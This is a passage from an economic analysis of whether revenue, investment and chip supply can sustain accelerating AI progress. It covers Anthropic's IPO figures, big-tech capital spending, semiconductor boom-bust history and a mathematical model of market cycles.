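C is capability, Y is income, T is training compute and D is data. If ECI points measure capability, the three terms have these meanings:

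- $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$ is the proportional rise in income from one extra point.
- $\varepsilon_{C,T}$ is the number of points gained from a 2.7-fold increase in training compute, which is about 6.5.
- $\varepsilon_{C,D}$ is the number of points gained from a 2.7-fold increase in data. AI companies disclose little about what they spend on data, so nobody has a good estimate of it. Counting only compute makes the channel look somewhat weaker than it is.

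Income can mean a company's revenue or a country's GDP, and the two give very different results. The condition also assumes that spending on compute and data doubles when income does.

If a company's revenue rises tenfold whenever its models gain 15 points, the company can then buy ten times as much compute. That compute adds about another 15 points, which raises revenue tenfold again. In natural logarithms, revenue grows by 0.154 per point, and each unit of growth in compute adds about 6.5 points. Multiplying the two gives 1.0, the break-even value. If the same rise in revenue took only 12 points, the product would be 1.25 and growth would speed up. If it took 20 points, the product would be 0.75 and growth would fade.

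Anthropic's accounts allow a rough comparison between revenue growth and model progress. The company earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Its models gained 16 ECI points over roughly the same time. Anthropic's revenue growth is an outlier, though. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue generally triples each year, while models gain about 17 points a year if compute adds 10 and algorithms add 7.

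| What grew | Growth | ECI points gained | Strength of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the invented example | 10-fold | 15 | 1.00 |
| Anthropic's revenue | 14-fold | 16 | 1.07 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 3.8-fold | 16 | 0.55 |
| A typical AI company's revenue | 3-fold | 17 | 0.42 |

Anthropic is slightly above break-even on revenue alone. Its spending on compute grew much more slowly than its revenue, falling from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Investors were paying for at least half of its computing power in early 2025, but a year later customers paid for all of it. Much of the new revenue therefore replaced investors' money instead of adding to it. Spending may catch up, since Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres total up to $807 billion over the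 next decade, according to a New York Times tally.

Even the revenue figures probably overstate the channel's strength, because revenue also grows as more people adopt AI. Existing customers now spend about $900 on Anthropic's models for every $100 they spent a year earlier. Some of that increase came from better models, but some came from companies giving tools they already had to more of their staff. If adoption explained half of the logarithmic growth in Anthropic's revenue, the channel's strength would fall from 1.07 to 0.54.

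Algorithms also account for part of the gain in capability. For the typical company, the 10 points a year from compute would raise revenue about 1.9-fold. That compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so its cost has about tripled each year even after accounting for better chips, and investors have covered the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that Y in the condition could also be read as everything an AI company can spend, including what it raises from investors. On this reading, the channel is stronger while investors are confident, but it can reverse when they lose confidence. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after the company disclosed some of its finances. If Anthropic sold 5% of its shares, it would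 raise about $25 billion less at the lower valuation, even though its models were no worse.

The capital channel does not have to reach 1 alone, because the full condition in Cunningham and colleagues' paper adds a term for the software loop and another for revenue that pays for research compute. With r at 1 and AI adding about 3% to research effort per ECI point, the software loop contributes 0.2. If compute makes up two-thirds of research effort, the research term is two-thirds of 0.42, or 0.28. Adding these to the capital channel's 0.42 gives the typical company a total of about 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this sum, and the true total is probably lower because the calculation attributes all revenue growth to better models. Still, the two loops combined could come fairly close to 1, even though each is far too weak to accelerate on its own.

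### The accounts for autumn 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are the four largest buyers of AI computing power. They made $207 billion of capital investments in the third quarter, mostly in chips and data centres, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at over $210 billion, using a broader measure of Amazon's spending, and the four companies' combined plans for all of 2026 at between $720 billion and $740 billion.

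The table compares the latest figures with those from a year earlier. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after paying for its operations and investments. All the figures cover periods that include part of an unfinished financial year, and American companies normally publish such results unaudited.

| Measure | Latest | A year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, four largest buyers, third quarter | $207 billion | $113 billion | Finance.ua |
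| Free cash flow, four largest buyers, past 12 months | $62 billion | $209 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Free cash flow, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, third quarter | −$45.2 billion | $36.4 billion | Finance.ua |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half | $16.3 billion | $1.16 billion | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs, first half | $8.95 billion | $2.33 billion | Hindustan Times |
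| Anthropic's operating loss, first half | $0.7 billion | $2.1 billion | Hindustan Times |

Until recently the large technology companies could pay for their data centres out of profits from older businesses such as search, shopping and office software. Three of the four now spend more than they take in. Amazon's free cash flow over 12 months fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

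These companies have turned to outside investors for money. Together with Oracle, they issued $218 billion of highly rated bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta up to $95 billion. For 2027, Bank of America forecasts that the largest data-centre companies will spend $1.16 trillion, with free cash flow of about minus $163 billion. Goldman Sachs expects them to take on another $400 billion of debt that year.

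AI may also be weakening one of the businesses that fund it. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and Alphabet's management acknowledged that AI answers do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

Many of the companies also depend on one another. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell AI chips, are supporting Meta's sale of securities. Disappointing AI revenue could therefore hurt the chip buyers, their suppliers and their investors at the same time.

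The accounts also contain good evidence that demand is real. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%, and Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded what the company could supply. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. It also had free cash flow of $18.6 billion in the quarter, so it was short of data-centre capacity rather than money.

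Anthropic is in better financial health than its headline loss suggests. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly because its rising valuation made its convertible notes more valuable. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, though its growth slowed in the third quarter.

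The boom is not yet short of customers or cash, but the companies have moved from spending money they already had to raising it from others.

### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Even willing lenders cannot support the present growth in spending for long. Tom's Hardware put the four largest buyers' 2026 spending at $725 billion, up 77% on 2025, based on plans the companies gave after their first-quarter results. The table continues that growth rate and compares the resulting spending with American GDP. The GDP figures start from the $31.5 trillion projected for 2026 in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) and grow by 3% a year in nominal terms.

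| Year | Spending at 77% growth | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2.3% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4.0% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 6.8% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 12% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 20% |
| 2031 | $12.6 trillion | 34% |
| 2032 | $22.3 trillion | 59% |
| 2033 | $39.5 trillion | 102% |

By 2030 four companies would be investing more than all American businesses and households invest today in buildings, equipment and software. In 2033 they would be spending more than the United States produces. Some of that spending goes to data centres abroad, but it would also exceed world GDP, which is roughly four times US GDP, less than three years later.

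Cunningham and colleagues call this problem "running out of GDP", after the title of a forthcoming paper by one of them, Basil Halperin. As they summarise it, productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. A company can spend a rising share of its income on chips for some years, and AI can take a rising share of the economy, but neither share can exceed 100%. Long before that, growth in spending on AI chips would have to slow to the growth rate of the economy.

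Forecasts for 2027 already include some of this slowdown. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the four companies and Oracle will spend $1.09 trillion, up 44% on 2026. At that rate, if chips keep improving 1.49-fold a year, the computing power sold would grow about 2.1-fold, compared with 2.5-fold recently. If spending grew only as fast as the economy, the computing power sold would still grow about 1.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every 20 months, almost entirely because of better chips.

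The natural reply is that AI will make the economy grow faster. Wachter and Wachter argue that the spending itself is evidence of this, because the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. They find that the AI sector would have to become about 2.7 times as productive to justify the investment. AI would then add a total of 5 to 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030 and make up 8% to 39% of the economy, depending on whether further productivity jumps of the same size follow.

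This method measures what the companies expect, which can be wrong. Telecommunications firms also expected large profits in the late 1990s, when their investment peaked at about 1.5% of American GDP. Wachter and Wachter put AI investment at 2.4% for 2026.

Even their most optimistic result would not help for long. If GDP in 2030 were 58% larger than in the table, the four companies' spending would be about 13% of GDP instead of 20%, but spending that grows 77% a year would make up the difference in less than ten months. The limit could disappear only if the economy's own growth rate kept rising, which would require AI to satisfy the condition for the capital channel at the level of GDP.

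It is far from doing so now. For a whole economy, break-even would require GDP to rise tenfold for every 15-point gain in ECI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. Wachter and Wachter's most optimistic result is much larger, but would still give a strength of only about 0.04 if models keep gaining 17 points a year until 2030.

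An AI company can therefore be close to break-even while the economy as a whole is far from it. The company grows by winning customers and investors who would have spent their money on something else, much as AI chips have taken factory capacity from phones. It can keep growing this way for years, but not indefinitely.

Defenders of the hardware loop have two reasonable answers. First, revenue understates AI's value. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues finds that chatbots are worth substantially more to users than AI companies earn from them, and the companies could collect more of that value by raising prices. Second, AI's effect on GDP could grow sharply as AI learns to do more kinds of work. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, the corresponding term is the share of production that AI does, and if AI came to do nearly all of it, economic growth could accelerate even without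 faster research. But to last until then, the capital channel would have to take up a growing share of an economy that AI had not yet transformed.

### Why chipmakers build less than their customers want

Several chip booms have ended in oversupply and losses. A typical cycle begins with a shortage, which raises prices and profits. Manufacturers then order new fabs, and because construction takes years, many open at about the same time, after demand has weakened. Most of a fab's costs are fixed, so owners keep their machines running and accept lower prices. When losses mount, they cancel expansion plans, which leads to the next shortage.

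The table shows three such downturns, using totals from industry associations. Sales of chipmaking equipment show how much chipmakers cut back on new capacity.

| Year | World chip sales | Equipment sales | Chip sales passed their old peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | fell 32%, from $204 billion to $139 billion | fell about 41%, then another 30% in 2002 | in 2004 |
| 2009 | fell 9%, from $249 billion to $226 billion | fell 46% | in 2010 |
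| 2023 | fell 8%, from $574 billion to $527 billion | fell 1% | in 2024 |

The causes differed. In 2001 internet and telecommunications companies had bought far more equipment than they could use. In 2009 a financial crisis reduced demand for nearly everything. In 2023 people had already bought computers and phones during the pandemic, and customers were working through large stocks of unused chips. Sales of chipmaking equipment held up that year partly because Chinese chipmakers were buying machines before export controls could stop them. Memory makers still suffered badly, and SK hynix roughly halved its investment.

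TSMC's spending shows how such a downturn can affect AI years later.

| Year | TSMC's capital spending | Share of its sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $36.3 billion | 48% |
| 2023 | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | 33% |
| 2026 (plan in January) | $52 to $56 billion | |

ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and orders for AI chips rose rapidly from 2023. But TSMC cut its investment in both 2023 and 2024, because the rest of its business was weak and it could not yet tell how long the new demand would last. Fabs it might have started in those years would be opening about now. Between 2023 and 2026, planned capital spending by the five largest American buyers rose about fivefold, while TSMC's rose less than twofold. In October 2026, TSMC raised its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44% but left its investment plan unchanged, Focus Taiwan reported.

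This caution makes sense for TSMC. If it builds too little, it loses some sales but keeps its factories full and can charge high prices. If it builds too much, it may have to write off a fab that cost $20 billion. Spread over five years, that is a charge of $4 billion a year, with no revenue from the fab to offset it.

Suppliers' caution about expanding weakens the hardware loop's capital channel now, because much of the extra money raises prices. But it also makes a severe glut of processors less likely than in 2001, when suppliers expanded as eagerly as their customers. The risk of a glut is higher for memory, because its makers are planning many new factories for the same years.

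Long contracts move part of the risk from chipmakers to buyers. Memory makers now require deposits, and Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. That figure includes energy and other supplies as well as computing equipment. Such contracts give suppliers a reason to build, and they would keep money flowing for a while after investors lost confidence. But they also make a buyer more likely to run out of cash, because it cannot cancel its orders.

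### A mathematical model of boom and bust

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, use a mathematical model to explore when a market for new technology becomes unstable. An AI winter is a period when interest in AI and funding for it collapse, as happened in the 1980s. The model has three equations:

$$\dot{x} = bz - dx$$

$$\dot{y} = ry\left(1 - \frac{y}{u}\right) - \alpha xy$$

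$$\dot{z} = \alpha xy - cz$$

In this model, x is supply, y is unmet demand, z is investment and u is the size of the market. Investment adds to supply at rate b, and supply wears out at rate d. Unmet demand recovers towards u at rate r and falls as customers buy. Here r is a growth rate, not the return to research. Sales attract new investment, and existing investment declines at rate c. α sets how strongly the market responds when supply meets demand.

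With the values Roman and Bertolotti chose, the market never takes off if α is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, it settles into a steady state. Above that, it cycles indefinitely. Strong sales attract so much investment that supply exhausts demand. Sales and investment then fall until supply has worn out and demand has recovered.

They then connect ten such markets, each linked to five others, and let demand in each market enlarge the markets linked to it. With strong enough links, the connected markets become chaotic even when α is 0.001, a fifth of the value at which a single market starts to cycle. Booms and busts tend to grow larger until demand collapses to zero. Networks with a few dominant hubs become unstable more easily than evenly connected ones.

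This last result is relevant to AI, where a few companies buy most of the chips and finance many of their own customers. The model also shows that ordinary reactions to strong sales can be enough to cause a bust, without an outside cause such as a war or a rise in interest rates.

The model is weak evidence about whether AI is heading for a bust. Roman and Bertolotti chose its parameters to illustrate possible patterns and did not fit them to data on AI. Their main comparison is a visual one, with the trade in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital collectibles whose market boomed and collapsed around 2021. They do not claim that a bust is inevitable. The model also leaves out prices, lenders and explicit construction delays, although those delays are a central cause of cycles in the chip industry. Its final collapse to zero does not match the history of semiconductors, whose sales passed their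 old peak within three years of each downturn. The chip industry's record is therefore a better guide to how a bust would unfold.

### What a crash would do to each loop

A funding crash would stop the growth of computing power much sooner than it reduced the amount in use. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years. Suppose every AI chip lasts exactly that long, and deliveries of computing power grew 2.5-fold each year before stopping completely. Most of the computing power would be in recent chips, so 94% of it would still be available after three years, 60% after five, and none after six.

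In practice, owners might keep old chips longer if they could not buy new ones, or switch them off sooner if electricity cost more than the chips' output was worth. Still, AI hardware does not last as long as earlier infrastructure. The investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), contrasts data centres with railways and calls data centres short-lived facilities that need frequent new hardware. Railways built in a nineteenth-century boom were useful for generations after their investors lost their money, but most chips bought in 2026 will be obsolete by the early 2030s.

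The software loop could continue on those chips as long as somebody paid for researchers, electricity and rent. A crash might make some of this cheaper. If a laboratory's budget halved but failing data-centre companies also halved their rental prices, it could run as many experiments as before. The laboratory would also have a stronger reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed amount of compute.

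The best-funded companies could keep going for some time. Anthropic's $131 billion would last more than seven years at the rate it spent on compute in the first half of 2026, even if it earned nothing. But if it had to pay the full $807 billion of its commitments evenly over ten years, the money would last less than two years. Some of those agreements are conditional, so the cost may be lower. Companies with less cash would have to sell themselves, shrink or close, which would leave fewer companies running the software loop.

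The chip technology channel would probably slow but not stop. In a downturn, chipmakers tend to cut research less than construction, because a company that falls a generation behind may never catch up. Intel, for instance, kept introducing a new generation of transistors about every two years through the slumps of 2001 and 2009. But with fewer buyers, improved chips would reach data centres more slowly.

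Chip production would suffer most and recover last. Companies would cancel fabs that had not yet opened, and toolmakers would lose skilled workers and some of their suppliers. When demand returned, the industry would have to rebuild that capacity before output could grow quickly again. If the timing followed that of TSMC's cuts in 2023 and 2024, the resulting shortage would be worst two or three years after the crash.

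A disappointing software loop could itself cause the crash. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors who buy the shares on that basis are funding chips now because they expect the software loop to work later. If models stopped improving, or if companies slowed their research for safety, investors would withdraw some of that money.

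Rapid software progress could also reduce the demand for chips, at least for a time. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. It would then need fewer chips to serve them unless usage grew by at least the same factor. If usage grew by more than that, Meta would need more chips, and the software improvement would bring more money into the capital channel.

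How quickly capital returned would depend on the cause of the crash. After a financial shock like that of 2009, AI systems would still be useful to paying customers, and spending could recover within a year or two. After a crash like that of 2001, companies would first have to find profitable work for the chips they already had.
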